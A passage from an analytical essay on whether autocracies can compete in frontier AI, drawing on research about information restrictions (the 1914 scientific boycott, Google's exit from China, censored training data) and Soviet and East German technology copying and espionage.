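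In his interview with The China Project, Huang says that ministers in imperial China had an informal right to criticise the emperor. Because no institutions protected them, they could use it safely only under a tolerant emperor, who needed the criticism least. Researchers and entrepreneurs whose freedom depends on the party's goodwill are in much the same position.

Lind replies that periods of tightening are part of the model, which she sums up as "allowing freedoms when you can and imposing controls when you must". In an interview with The Wire China, she compares it to constantly adjusting a sail. The crackdown that began in 2020 wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of technology companies, but the government later eased it and brought Ma back into favour. She adds that officials deliberately kept AI regulation light throughout. Smart authoritarianism may be only an interlude, but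 Singapore's has lasted more than 60 years.

She also argues that China's AI industry did not exist before Xi, so his policies cannot have stopped innovation. The industry has succeeded, but it began before Xi. Microsoft opened its Beijing laboratory in 1998, and many of the people who built the industry trained during the more open years before he took power. We would therefore also expect AI to have grown under Xi if Kuo's suggestion about running on fumes is right.

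Lind's theory could explain anything, because if a crackdown and its reversal both count as sensible adjustments, neither can be evidence against it. But she names some warning signs in advance: Xi might promote officials for loyalty instead of competence, isolate China from foreign research networks, or frighten the people who write the party's confidential internal reports into leaving out bad news. She told The Wire China that there were already stories of those reports becoming more flattering, and that the "jury is still out" on how long the system can last. According to a June 2025 Hoover Institution advisory, the Chinese government sincerely welcomes foreign research collaborators on its own terms, but party bodies now take a more direct part in running universities and companies.

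But a government can become more repressive without giving its researchers less freedom. Bequelin argues that a regime can loosen control safely only if it knows a great deal about what people are thinking and doing. A government with excellent surveillance can risk letting its scientists travel and argue, because it expects to notice trouble early.

### Turning autocracy into an advantage

Zhang goes further than Lind, arguing in The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage* that autocracies have a built-in advantage in AI. Their police want surveillance technology, which gives companies a large and reliable customer. Government contracts can also give companies access to data that Western firms would struggle to get, and she cites research by the economist David Yang and colleagues on Chinese firms that benefited in this way. Officials enforce privacy and copyright laws loosely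 when they conflict with the national goal of developing AI. The state also supplies money and coordinates public and private organisations.

The data argument works well for facial recognition. A company needs very large numbers of labelled faces, and a police force with cameras everywhere can provide them. The European Union, by contrast, has banned most use of the technology in public places. But autocracies may borrow some of their advantage even in tools of repression, since the censorship system that Eddie Yang tested could also benefit from the existence of the free world.

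It works much less well for general-purpose language models, which learn mainly from text and code. Camera footage of a railway station won't teach a model to write software. Falcon, the Emirati language model that Zhang gives as her first example, learned mostly from public web pages, which developers anywhere could have collected. The Emirati hospital records she mentions might help a company build a medical system but would add little to a general model's overall ability.

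For language models, political control can also reduce the supply of data. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, early Chinese models were built on open models such as Meta's Llama, which had been trained on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia that contain material censored in China. In 2023, officials drafted a rule requiring all training data to comply with the government's information controls, but they did not adopt it in that form. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* says that in practice developers must still leave politically sensitive data out of training and filter their models' output. Chenggang Xu and others expected censorship to hold Chinese language models back, but Lind told Hendrix that autocracies did not seem to be at a disadvantage in AI.

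China's limits on data are also tighter than Zhang's argument might suggest. Chambers, a legal publisher, lists a personal information law, a data security law and specific rules on facial recognition. Companies have their own reasons to keep data private. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* describes how Alibaba and Tencent refused to give customers' loan records to a national credit-scoring scheme. An autocracy may have a huge amount of data but be unable to give all of it to whoever is training the best model.

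Copyright is the part of Zhang's legal argument that applies most directly to language models. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, although the judge had ruled that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use. A Chinese company that runs little risk of such a lawsuit can save money. But American developers have trained on huge numbers of books anyway, so the saving is unlikely to decide who builds the best model.

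Light regulation may also help. In a paper on China's AI rules, Zhang (2024) says it could give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over European and American ones, but warns that slow regulation could lead to accidents or even disasters. In The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*, she describes a cycle in which officials let an industry grow, suddenly become strict and then relax again, so Chinese companies can't count on leniency.

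China may also have a data advantage in industry, apart from any it gains through surveillance. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models help Chinese companies use AI in factories, logistics and robotics, which generates real-world data. That data could matter a great deal for robots. But it comes from having a large manufacturing sector, and a democracy with as many factories could collect the same data.

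This leaves state support as the most plausible advantage autocracies have in frontier language models. An autocratic government can direct money, electricity and chips to AI companies without winning an election. Zhang herself points out that the Emirates could buy advanced chips freely while Western restrictions could hold China back. For these models, her argument is therefore mostly about resources, which democracies can also supply if voters or investors are willing to pay.

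### What each view predicts

Three changes would help distinguish these views from each other and from the original argument. The autocracy might lose access to foreign papers, people and models while its supply of chips stayed the same. Its government might become more repressive at home. Or its developers might get as much compute as their rivals. Huang himself predicts the effect of losing access, and Lind warns about repression that spreads into research and business. The other predictions are inferences from each argument.

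| View | Foreign access ends | Domestic repression rises | Compute becomes equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original argument: openness at home is necessary | Copying slows, and the autocracy falls further behind | Research gets worse | Democracies still lead |
| Borrowing (Huang) | Innovation becomes costlier and narrower, and the gap grows | Little changes unless repression also cuts foreign ties | The gap narrows for as long as access lasts |
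| Selective openness (Lind) | Research suffers, but domestic universities and firms limit the damage | Little changes until control reaches laboratories, firms or promotions | The autocracy competes at the frontier, perhaps at a small disadvantage |
| Autocratic advantage (Zhang) | Little changes | Surveillance AI improves, with little effect on language models | The autocracy moves ahead |

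## What happens to research when information is restricted

Huang and Lind both expect research to suffer when an autocracy loses contact with the outside world, but they disagree about how much. Although no government has yet cut a leading AI laboratory off completely, scientists in other fields have lost access to journals, conferences and search engines, and economists have measured the effect on their work. Other economists have compared democracies with autocracies, a more obvious way to test Popper's belief that science flourishes in open societies, but their results are much harder to interpret.

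### Comparing democracies with autocracies

Democracies produce more patents than autocracies on average, but they also tend to be richer and better educated. In *Does democracy cause innovation?* (2017), Gao, Zang and colleagues therefore tested whether countries invent more after they become democratic. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in countries that democratised with the change over the same years in countries that did not. Across 156 countries between 1964 and 2010, they found that democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or how original they were.

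Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, reached the opposite conclusion, that democracy promotes innovation, using data on 132 countries from 1980 to 2017. They found that the size of the effect depends on things like a country's wealth and trade. Their method accounts for the tendency of inventive countries to stay inventive, and it uses past values of the data to reduce the risk of confusing cause and effect. But they counted trademark applications as well as patents, and a company can register a brand name without inventing anything.

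Ahmed, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Democracy’s limited impact on innovation*, found no significant relationship between democracy and a broad index of technological and creative output in 61 developing countries from 2013 to 2020. Eight years is a short time to look for a relationship, since few countries change their political system that quickly.

Perhaps only some parts of democracy matter for research. *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation* (Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim, 2024) tested two of them, press freedom and market institutions such as secure property rights. It compared American patents granted to inventors from 121 countries between 2000 and 2010 with each country's democracy score, which runs from −10 to 10. A one-point rise in the score went with a rise of about 0.93 points in press freedom, and each point of press freedom went with about 0.5% more patents. For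 a country that moves from −6 to 6, roughly the distance between an autocracy and a democracy, the paper estimates a 5.9% gain in patents through press freedom. The estimated gain through market institutions was about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero.

Even 5.9% is a small gain for such a large political change, and other effects may outweigh it. When Yoon and his co-authors combined all the effects, more democracy was associated with fewer patents. Their estimate implies that the same 12-point move would reduce patents by almost 30%, though it is too imprecise to rule out no effect. They measured patents only two years after the democracy score, so some of this may reflect the turmoil that often comes with a change of regime. Their press freedom index is also a rough guide to what researchers can read. It covers internet censorship, but much of it concerns violence against journalists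 and control of the media.

The disagreement between these studies isn't surprising, because patents are a poor measure of research. A company applies for an American patent when it wants to stop competitors from copying its product in America, so exporters file many and secretive firms file few. Much AI research is never patented, because developers publish it, release it as code or keep it to themselves.

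Regimes also change rarely, and these methods rely mainly on the countries that do change, so China provides very little evidence. Its democracy score stayed the same from 2000 to 2010, while the number of US patents granted to Chinese inventors grew about twentyfold. A study of democratisation has to attribute that growth to something else, but it can't show whether China would have done even better with a free press.

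When a country's regime changes, other things that affect research usually change too. South Korea became a democracy in the late 1980s, just as its companies were investing heavily in electronics. Russian scientists gained the freedom to publish and travel around the time their laboratories ran out of money. Comparisons between countries have a similar problem, because economists can adjust for income and schooling but not for every difference between countries such as Denmark and Turkmenistan.

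### The scientific break of 1914

A natural experiment avoids much of this difficulty, because an outside event restricts information for some researchers and not for others. The First World War is a dramatic example. It split the scientific world between the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. Allied scientists lost contact with Germany, which had won more than 40% of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and German scientists were cut off from almost every other major scientific power.

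Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the break partly from the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals when they arrived. Before the First World War, a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard. It took about 500 days in 1917 and still took about 100 in the early 1920s. Delivery of the British journal *Nature* also slowed, but only from 10 days to 27.

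The isolation outlasted the war because Allied scientists organised a boycott. Conference organisers excluded Germans from every international meeting in 1919 and still excluded them from about half in 1925. The boycott formally ended in 1926.

As the journals slowed down, scientists' citations of recent enemy research fell by about 85% relative to their citations of research from their own country. They more likely didn't know about the new work than refused to credit it out of hostility. Iaria and colleagues found no similar fall in citations of enemy papers from before the war, which scientists already had on their shelves.

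Iaria and colleagues tested whether this harmed the scientists' own research by comparing fields that had relied on the enemy's best research with fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on Germany. Before the war, about 32% of their citations to leading research were to work from the enemy camp, compared with 6% for American biologists. The biochemists therefore had much more to lose from the break with Germany, although both groups worked in the same country during the same war. Comparing only output before and after 1914 would not have separated the effect of the break from the many other ways war disrupts science.

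After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 33% relative to the biologists'. Italian physicists had relied even more on research from the other side, and the estimates imply that they published 55% fewer papers than they would have if their field had drawn all its leading research from home.

These effects are large, and they hold up against most of the obvious objections. They hardly change when chemists, many of whom were working on poison gas, are excluded. Obituaries show that scientists who had relied on foreign research did not die in unusual numbers. The same pattern appears within the United States, where there was no fighting. The more international fields could still have suffered more for other reasons, such as the loss of visiting students, but isolation would have caused that harm too.

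By 1927, German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, but the affected scientists still had not caught up by 1930. Access to journals may not be enough for scientists who have missed a decade of a fast-moving field. One reason may be that they lack tacit knowledge, since the boycott also kept people from meeting and training with each other.

This is good evidence that losing foreign research does harm, as Huang would expect. American biochemists could publish what they liked, criticise their colleagues and vote, but these freedoms did not make up for the loss of good work from abroad, and their output fell by a third. Because these scientists were free, their case is weak evidence about the effects of repression at home. We would need different evidence to judge whether good foreign research can make up for repression.

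### China after Google

Chinese researchers have experienced a milder version of this. Google entered mainland China in 2006, agreed to censor its results, and had about 40% of the search market by the end of 2009. In January 2010, after a cyber-attack that originated in China, Google said it would stop censoring. By the end of June, its search engine was extremely hard to use from the mainland. The authorities blocked the rest of its services in 2014.

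Just before Google withdrew, *Nature* surveyed nearly 800 Chinese researchers and found that more than 80% used Google search to find papers (cited in Hussinger and Palladini, 2024, *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation*). Google's main rival, Baidu, favoured Chinese-language pages and was much worse at finding foreign ones. The papers remained online after the withdrawal, so researchers who already knew where to look could still read them.

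Hussinger and Palladini studied economists, who need little equipment and publish mostly in journals. They compared 1,141 economists at universities in mainland China with 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan, where Google still worked. After Google's withdrawal, the mainland economists' output fell by about 28% relative to the others, counting a two-author paper as half a paper for each author. Citations of their work fell by about 30%. The average economist had published little to begin with, so the drop in output amounts to roughly one fewer paper per economist every 12 years.

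Mainland economists who worked with foreign co-authors lost less, about 20%. This supports the explanation that the others lacked information, because a colleague in London can email a paper or mention a new result. It is also a small example of importing information, since personal contacts replaced part of what the search engine had supplied.

The 28% figure warrants caution. The fall began within a year, which is fast for a field where papers often spend many months under review. Hussinger and Palladini suggest that authors struggled to find the extra material referees wanted in the last rounds of revision. That is possible, but another event in 2010 could also have caused part of the fall. Their sample includes only economists who published both before and after 2010, so it leaves out the many younger researchers who were entering Chinese universities. The gap narrowed over time, perhaps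 because people found other ways to search.

Companies also suffered when Google left China. Kong and colleagues, in *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* (2022), compared Chinese firms whose earlier patents had cited foreign ones with firms whose patents had not. After Google's departure, the firms that relied on foreign knowledge produced fewer and weaker inventions and cited fewer foreign patents. The damage lasted, unlike the economists' losses, and was greater in industries where foreign technology dominated and in regions with additional local web filters.

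Zheng and Wang (2020) studied the complete block of June 2014. They matched American patent filings by inventors in China with similar filings from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After the block, inventors in China drew on ideas closer to the ones they already knew, and their inventions lost economic value. The change was larger in fields close to science and smaller for inventors with many collaborators.

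Zheng and Wang argue that a search engine not only saves time but also shows people things they did not know to look for. Researchers who need a particular paper will usually find a way to get it, but they won't look for one they have never heard of. Lind's smart authoritarians tend to slow foreign websites down instead of blocking them, because they expect serious users to persevere. Zheng and Wang's results suggest that the inconvenience hinders researchers more than these governments expect.

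They also help to separate research openness from political openness. Google's Chinese search engine was already censoring political results before 2010. When Google left, foreign knowledge became harder to find, but the government did not become more or less democratic. A state that blocked political news but left scientific search alone might avoid much of this damage, although China found the two hard to separate in practice because the same company supplied both.

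### Censored training data

Censorship is also a problem for AI developers because it can affect the material their models learn from. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared Chinese-language Wikipedia, which has been blocked on the mainland since 2015, with Baidu Baike. Baidu Baike checks edits before publishing them, requires editors to register under their real names, and allows only government media as sources on some sensitive subjects. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a Baidu entry on the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the site returned an error.

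The study examined word embeddings, not the large language models that now power chatbots. This older technique represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. Another team had already made embeddings from each encyclopedia with the same algorithm, so any differences came from the text. "Democracy" was closer to words such as "stability" in the Wikipedia version and to words such as "chaos" in the Baidu version.

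Yang and Roberts then built a program on each set of embeddings to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative. Both programs learned from the same examples, but they disagreed significantly about headlines on subjects such as elections, protests and the Communist Party. A developer who chose the larger encyclopedia could therefore build political bias into a product without intending to.

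Baidu Baike also had about 16 times as many entries as the uncensored source, and other researchers had found that its embeddings did better on certain tasks. Censorship distorted what the software learned about politics, but there is no sign in this study that it made the software worse at language in general.

Censorship caused part of Wikipedia's disadvantage. Yang and Roberts cite research showing that after an earlier block, in 2005, even people outside mainland China wrote less for the Chinese edition because they had lost so many of their readers. A government that blocks an open network can therefore shrink it for everyone who uses that language.

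Eddie Yang's later experiment, on software that identifies posts to censor, is the main evidence that data from freer countries can make up for censorship. People who fear punishment avoid saying what they think, so the software has too few examples of the speech it is supposed to catch. Yang calls this an "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), more data of the same kind barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese-speaking Twitter users on similar subjects improved the system significantly.

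The design suits Yang's question, but it limits what we can infer from the result about frontier AI. Censorship removes exactly the material that a censor's software needs, so Yang's case is close to the worst one for an autocracy. Censorship does much less harm to a model that writes software or proves theorems, because censors have little reason to delete computer code or mathematics.

Even for censorship, imported data are an imperfect substitute. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026), people on Chinese platforms such as Weibo often use coded language to get past the censors, which Twitter users don't need to do. A system trained on Twitter data might recognise open criticism but miss a pun that Weibo users would understand.

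*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) warns that censorship and propaganda in autocracies can also influence AI systems built in democracies, because those systems learn from some of the same text. A later paper by Waight, Yang and their co-authors, *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, found that this was already happening. Censored text is therefore a handicap for developers in both democracies and autocracies, though those in autocracies have fewer alternatives if they cannot use foreign material.

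### How large the losses are

If openness is helpful but not necessary, extra resources should be able to make up for its loss. One simple way to measure a loss is by how many researchers a country would need afterwards to match the earlier output of 100. That number is 100 divided by the share of output that remains. If output falls by 28%, for example, the country would need about 139 researchers (100 / 0.72).

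| Group | Estimated fall in papers | Researchers needed to replace 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland Chinese economists with foreign co-authors, after Google left | 20% | 125 |
| Mainland Chinese economists on average, after Google left | 28% | 139 |
| American biochemists, after 1914 | 33% | 149 |
| Italian physicists, after 1914 | 55% | 222 |

These are serious losses, but a large and determined state could make up for most of them. China could train 40% or 50% more researchers in a field it considered important, and could even double the number over a decade or two. The calculation assumes that the additional researchers are as good as the existing ones and do not get in each other's way, so the number actually needed would be higher.

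More importantly, it also treats all papers as equal. Frontier research depends heavily on a few exceptional people, and they seem to lose the most when information becomes scarce. Among the economists Hussinger and Palladini studied, the quarter whose earlier work had the most impact published 39.5% less after Google left, compared with 20% less for the bottom quarter. After 1914, the more productive scientists also lost many more papers than the less productive ones, although they had been publishing more and their percentage fall was smaller. A country can't easily make up for such losses by employing 1.65 ordinary scientists for each outstanding one.

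One result from Iaria and colleagues, who also counted papers that led to a Nobel Prize nomination, does look like a barrier. Before the war, a scientist in a field that depended on foreign research had roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of publishing such a paper in any given year. For a field like American biochemistry, the estimated fall was about as large as that chance, so the break had effectively reduced it to zero. But the estimate rests on only 234 nominees across all countries and fields, so the true fall could easily have been much smaller.

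The history of physics also counts against a complete barrier. Werner Heisenberg worked out the first full version of quantum mechanics in Germany in 1925, while the boycott was still in force and after German physicists had missed many of the world's most important conferences for years. They were not fully isolated, however. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, whose country had stayed neutral, lectured at Göttingen in 1922, and Heisenberg later worked with him in Copenhagen. For researchers, a few excellent contacts may be worth more than many ordinary ones.

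The measured losses therefore look like a handicap, and a heavy one for a country that wants to lead. But they come from partial restrictions. Harvard still received German journals, although late, and Chinese economists who lost access to a search engine could still open the papers. A state that lost foreign papers, colleagues and data all at once might fare much worse than any group in the table.

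## The Soviet Union: what copying and espionage could and could not supply

For decades, Soviet rulers restricted access to foreign papers, colleagues and data, bringing the country closer than any other major scientific power to losing all three at once. The Soviet Union also stole foreign technology on a huge scale. Any explanation of its record has to account for why its researchers were among the best in the world in mathematics and theoretical physics, and why its computers stayed years behind even when its spies were most successful.

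### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the best example of successful Soviet copying. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Lavrenty Beria, the former secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, insisted on following it because he trusted a tested design more than his own scientists' ideas. The bomb the Soviets exploded in August 1949 was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

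The project could use this information because it already had first-rate physicists. In 1940 Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Two years later Flyorov, who knew the field well enough to notice that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Soviet scientists also had to check the stolen figures, find uranium and build a reactor. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that they could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without help from spies. In 1951 they tested a design of their own, which was lighter and more powerful than the copy.

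Espionage therefore saved the Soviet Union perhaps two or three years, which mattered a great deal at the start of the Cold War. But bombs are unusually worth copying, because a 1945 design was still a devastating weapon in 1949, whereas a computer or an AI model can be out of date in four years.

### Learning theory from Moscow and Kyiv

Soviet researchers also did important and original early work on machine learning. In the late 1960s Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, asked when a machine that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. A machine that can choose from a very flexible set of rules may fit quirks of its examples that new ones don't share. Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured this flexibility, now called the VC dimension, by the largest number of points that the rules can sort into two groups in every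 possible way. A straight line can separate three points on a page in every way, provided they are not in a row, but no arrangement of four points allows this, so straight lines on a page have a VC dimension of three.

With a VC dimension of *d* and *n* training examples, the error rates on the training examples and on new cases are very unlikely to differ by more than roughly √(*d* ln *n* / *n*), ignoring constants. For *d* = 10, this limit is about 26 percentage points with 1,000 examples and about 3 with 100,000. The theory became a foundation of the field, although it explains little about today's largest networks, which do much better on new cases than such limits suggest.

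In Kyiv, Alexey Ivakhnenko was building networks with many layers. Each unit in his method combined two inputs in a quadratic formula, which he fitted to one part of the data. He then tested the units on another part, kept the best, and used their outputs as inputs for the next layer. He added layers until the test results stopped improving. In 1971 he described an eight-layer network in an American engineering journal. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber credits Ivakhnenko and his colleague Valentin Lapa with the first working method of deep learning, the use of many-layered networks, which underlies current AI models.

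These achievements show that a closed state can produce original AI research. But the researchers needed very little equipment, and others developed many of the practical applications. Vapnik left for Bell Laboratories in New Jersey around 1990, where he and his colleagues developed the support vector machine, one of the most widely used classification methods of the following decade.

### Seminars in a closed state

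Soviet mathematicians kept up a lively exchange of ideas largely by talking to each other. Israel Gelfand started a weekly seminar at Moscow State University in 1943 and ran it for more than 40 years. Sessions lasted for hours, and students sat alongside famous professors. Gelfand interrupted speakers constantly, sometimes asking a student to explain what the speaker had just said. The physicist Lev Landau ran a similarly harsh seminar. These seminars fit Polanyi's picture of scientists who watch and criticise each other's work, although he regarded the Soviet Union as hostile to free science.

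Mathematics was relatively safe because party officials considered subjects such as algebra and topology apolitical and censors left them alone, according to *The Soviet Paradox*, an article in the student magazine WUPR. Talent was also unusually concentrated in mathematics, since able students had few other careers that were both prestigious and free of ideology. Most leading mathematicians worked in Moscow or Leningrad and could meet every week without needing permission to travel.

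Contact with foreigners was much harder. According to the Harvard Gazette's *After the Cold War*, Soviet and Western mathematicians rarely collaborated or exchanged ideas before the Soviet collapse. The state also interfered with mathematicians at home. In the 1970s Moscow State University turned away many gifted Jewish applicants by giving them especially difficult entrance examination problems. From 1978 volunteers taught some of them advanced mathematics in flats and borrowed classrooms, until the KGB, the Soviet security service, arrested two of the organisers in 1982. The seminars show that researchers in a very repressive country can argue freely about their work, but this freedom depended on officials' lack of interest.

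### Genetics under Lysenko

Biologists fared much worse. In the 1920s and early 1930s the Soviet Union was one of the leading countries in genetics, and the American geneticist Hermann Muller, a future Nobel laureate, moved there to work. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, denied that genes existed and said that farmers could change a crop's heredity by changing the conditions in which it grew. He promised quick harvests to a government that had caused a famine, and his theory fit the official belief that a new environment could change living things, including people.

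Criticizing Lysenko was dangerous. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's most eminent plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. At a meeting of the agricultural academy in August 1948, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his report. Officials then closed laboratories, dismissed geneticists and removed genetics from the curriculum. Lysenko kept much of his power until 1964, and his influence held back Soviet biology for many of the years in which scientists elsewhere worked out the structure of DNA and the genetic code.

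Soviet genetics was a strong field, and it collapsed because the government stopped biologists from criticising a false theory. Foreign restrictions and a lack of money cannot explain the collapse, because Western geneticists published their results, fruit flies are cheap, and Soviet biologists had been capable of excellent work.

Physics narrowly escaped the same treatment. Officials planned a conference for March 1949 to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist", then cancelled it. Holloway recounts a story in which the bomb project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, told Beria that if they rejected these theories they would have to reject the bomb as well. The story may be embellished, but physics did differ from genetics. Stalin needed a bomb that worked, and a test explosion would show whether his physicists were right, whereas Lysenko could blame a bad harvest on the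 weather or on saboteurs.

### The decision to copy IBM

Soviet computer engineers designed their own machines before they turned to copying. Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow designed the BESM-6, which entered production in the late 1960s and performed about a million operations per second. It was slower than the fastest American machine of the time, but it was a good design, and Soviet scientists used it for about 20 years. The larger problem was that Soviet computers could not run each other's programs, so people kept rewriting the same software.

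The American company IBM had already dealt with this problem. Its System/360, announced in 1964, was a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. The Soviet Union decided to copy it, apparently making the final choice in 1969, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980). Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project. The new machines, called ES EVM or Ryad, made up almost the whole Soviet bloc effort in general-purpose computers. Lebedev opposed the plan, but it was reasonable because IBM's design was proven and already had a large library of software, much of it public.

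Western experts judged that Soviet engineers took about as long to copy IBM's operating systems as IBM had needed to develop them. The CIA attributed this to many small differences in hardware and to inexperience in testing large systems, a skill that engineers could not easily learn from documents. IBM's lowest-level programs depended on the exact speed of its components, so Soviet engineers had to write their own. Managers also struggled to motivate young programmers to do tedious translation work.

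In one model, the ES-1050, engineers used circuit boards with 12 layers, which Western publications had praised. American designers typically used no more than four for similar boards, because every extra layer increased the number of faulty boards. The Soviet engineers had read about the promise of the idea, but the CIA thought they may not have realised that the Americans had since lost their enthusiasm. American engineers could have learned about the problems from colleagues or from their own factories.

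The Ryad machines worked, and some were more than simple copies. An East German model ran an unmodified IBM operating system and combined several features that no single IBM model had. But the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared installation dates and found that Soviet models in both the first two generations reached users about seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts. Allowing for quality, quantity and price added about another four years. Soviet engineers were improving their computers about as fast as IBM was, so the lag stayed about the same.

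A company that copied IBM could still overtake it. Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of the System/360, left IBM and in 1975 began selling a compatible computer that was faster than IBM's own. He knew the original design thoroughly, and his Japanese partner, Fujitsu, could make advanced components. The Soviet teams had the manuals but lacked Amdahl's experience and factories like Fujitsu's.

### Why chips were harder to copy

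The factories mattered most for chips. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller describes how a Soviet engineer returned from studying in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments chip. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of microelectronics, gave him three months to copy it exactly. Engineers can strip a chip down layer by layer and photograph the circuit, but the photographs don't show the temperatures, chemical purity or machine settings needed to make thousands of working chips.

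Soviet engineers ran into this difficulty when they copied another Texas Instruments family, the 7400 series. Their first diagrams were identical to the American ones, according to the CIA, but later versions had an extra transistor. American manufacturers kept the circuit fast by adding gold to one precise part of the chip. Soviet factories apparently could not do this well enough, so the designers had to change the circuit.

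Advanced chips also kept improving while the Soviets copied them. The number of components on a chip doubled about every two years, so one seven years out of date had roughly one-eleventh as many as a current one (2^3.5 ≈ 11). Each generation needed finer patterns, cleaner materials and better machines, so learning to copy one chip only partly prepared engineers to copy the next. In 1985 the CIA estimated that Soviet microprocessors were four to six years behind American ones and expected the gap to grow.

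Low production also gave Soviet factories fewer chances to learn. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Major American manufacturers said that high volume had helped them find which production steps were ruining their chips. The chips that Soviet factories did make went first to the armed forces and other priority users.

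Even buying a complete factory did not always secure the production it was meant to provide. A Japanese company built the Soviet Union a plant in Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, and handed it over in December 1976 with extensive documentation. The plant could in theory produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of capacity. According to the CIA's information, the Japanese equipment worked well, but the Soviet metals were too poor in quality. The Japanese company had stopped making this kind of memory by the end of 1976.

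### How much the spies obtained

The best-known account of Soviet technological espionage comes from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. Starting in 1981, he handed over about 4,000 secret documents. Weiss (1996), who helped plan the American response as a member of President Reagan's National Security Council staff, describes them in *Duping the Soviets*. The documents named more than 200 officers in the KGB's technology branch stationed in the West. These officers had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of the requests they received.

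The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) gives a lower rate, reporting that Soviet agencies met about a third of more than 3,500 requests each year. The two figures may be compatible, because unmet requests stayed on the list. If agencies met a third of the outstanding requests every year, they would meet about 70% of the original list within three years.

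The programme brought in 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of equipment and about 100,000 documents a year. More than 5,000 military research projects a year benefited in the early 1980s. Spies, trade officials, visiting scientists and ordinary purchases all contributed. When Soviet organisations could not get something openly, a state committee passed the job to the intelligence services, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982). The Pentagon published its report while arguing for tighter export controls, so it had good reason to stress how useful these acquisitions were.

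But much of the material was useful. Designers who copied an American machine for testing memory chips saved several hundred person-years of work. The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* calls Western technology a major factor in Soviet progress in microelectronics and computers. Yet Weiss puts Soviet computers and microelectronics more than a decade behind Western standards. Without the stolen technology, the gap would probably have been wider.

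The Pentagon report judged that the Soviet Union had reached an adequate level in nearly all important military technologies but still depended on the West for new ideas. Copying also restricted what Soviet engineers could try next. Once the Soviet bloc had invested heavily in IBM-compatible machines and software, its future computers had to follow IBM's decisions.

Depending on stolen technology was also risky. The CIA learned from Vetrov's documents what technology the KGB wanted and arranged for it to receive altered versions. Weiss, who proposed the operation, writes that doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and that flawed plans disrupted chemical plants. In the same period, Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and the KGB's technology network in Europe collapsed. A country that relies on theft can lose its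 supply much faster than it can build a research system to replace it.

### East Germany's stolen productivity

Economists have measured the effects of industrial espionage most precisely for East Germany. Its security service, the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information its informants sent from the West, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses it to test whether stolen information helped East German industry catch up with West Germany's.

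The 2017 version of the paper describes a database of 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. Glitz and Meyersson used the Stasi's keywords to assign the items to 16 industries, then compared the flow of items into each industry with changes in its total factor productivity, meaning how much it produced from a given amount of labour and equipment. As a check, they sorted the items with Vapnik's support vector machine.

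East German industries that received more stolen information closed more of the gap with their West German counterparts over the next three years. The Stasi may have targeted industries that were about to improve anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting, often because they had retired or lost their jobs. They found an effect at least as large. The information had no clear effect on how other Western countries performed relative to West Germany, as one would expect if only East Germany was using it.

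The published version estimates that, without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East Germany was a third as productive as West Germany with espionage, it would have been about 29% as productive without it. Espionage brought a large return on a fairly small budget, but most of the productivity gap remained.

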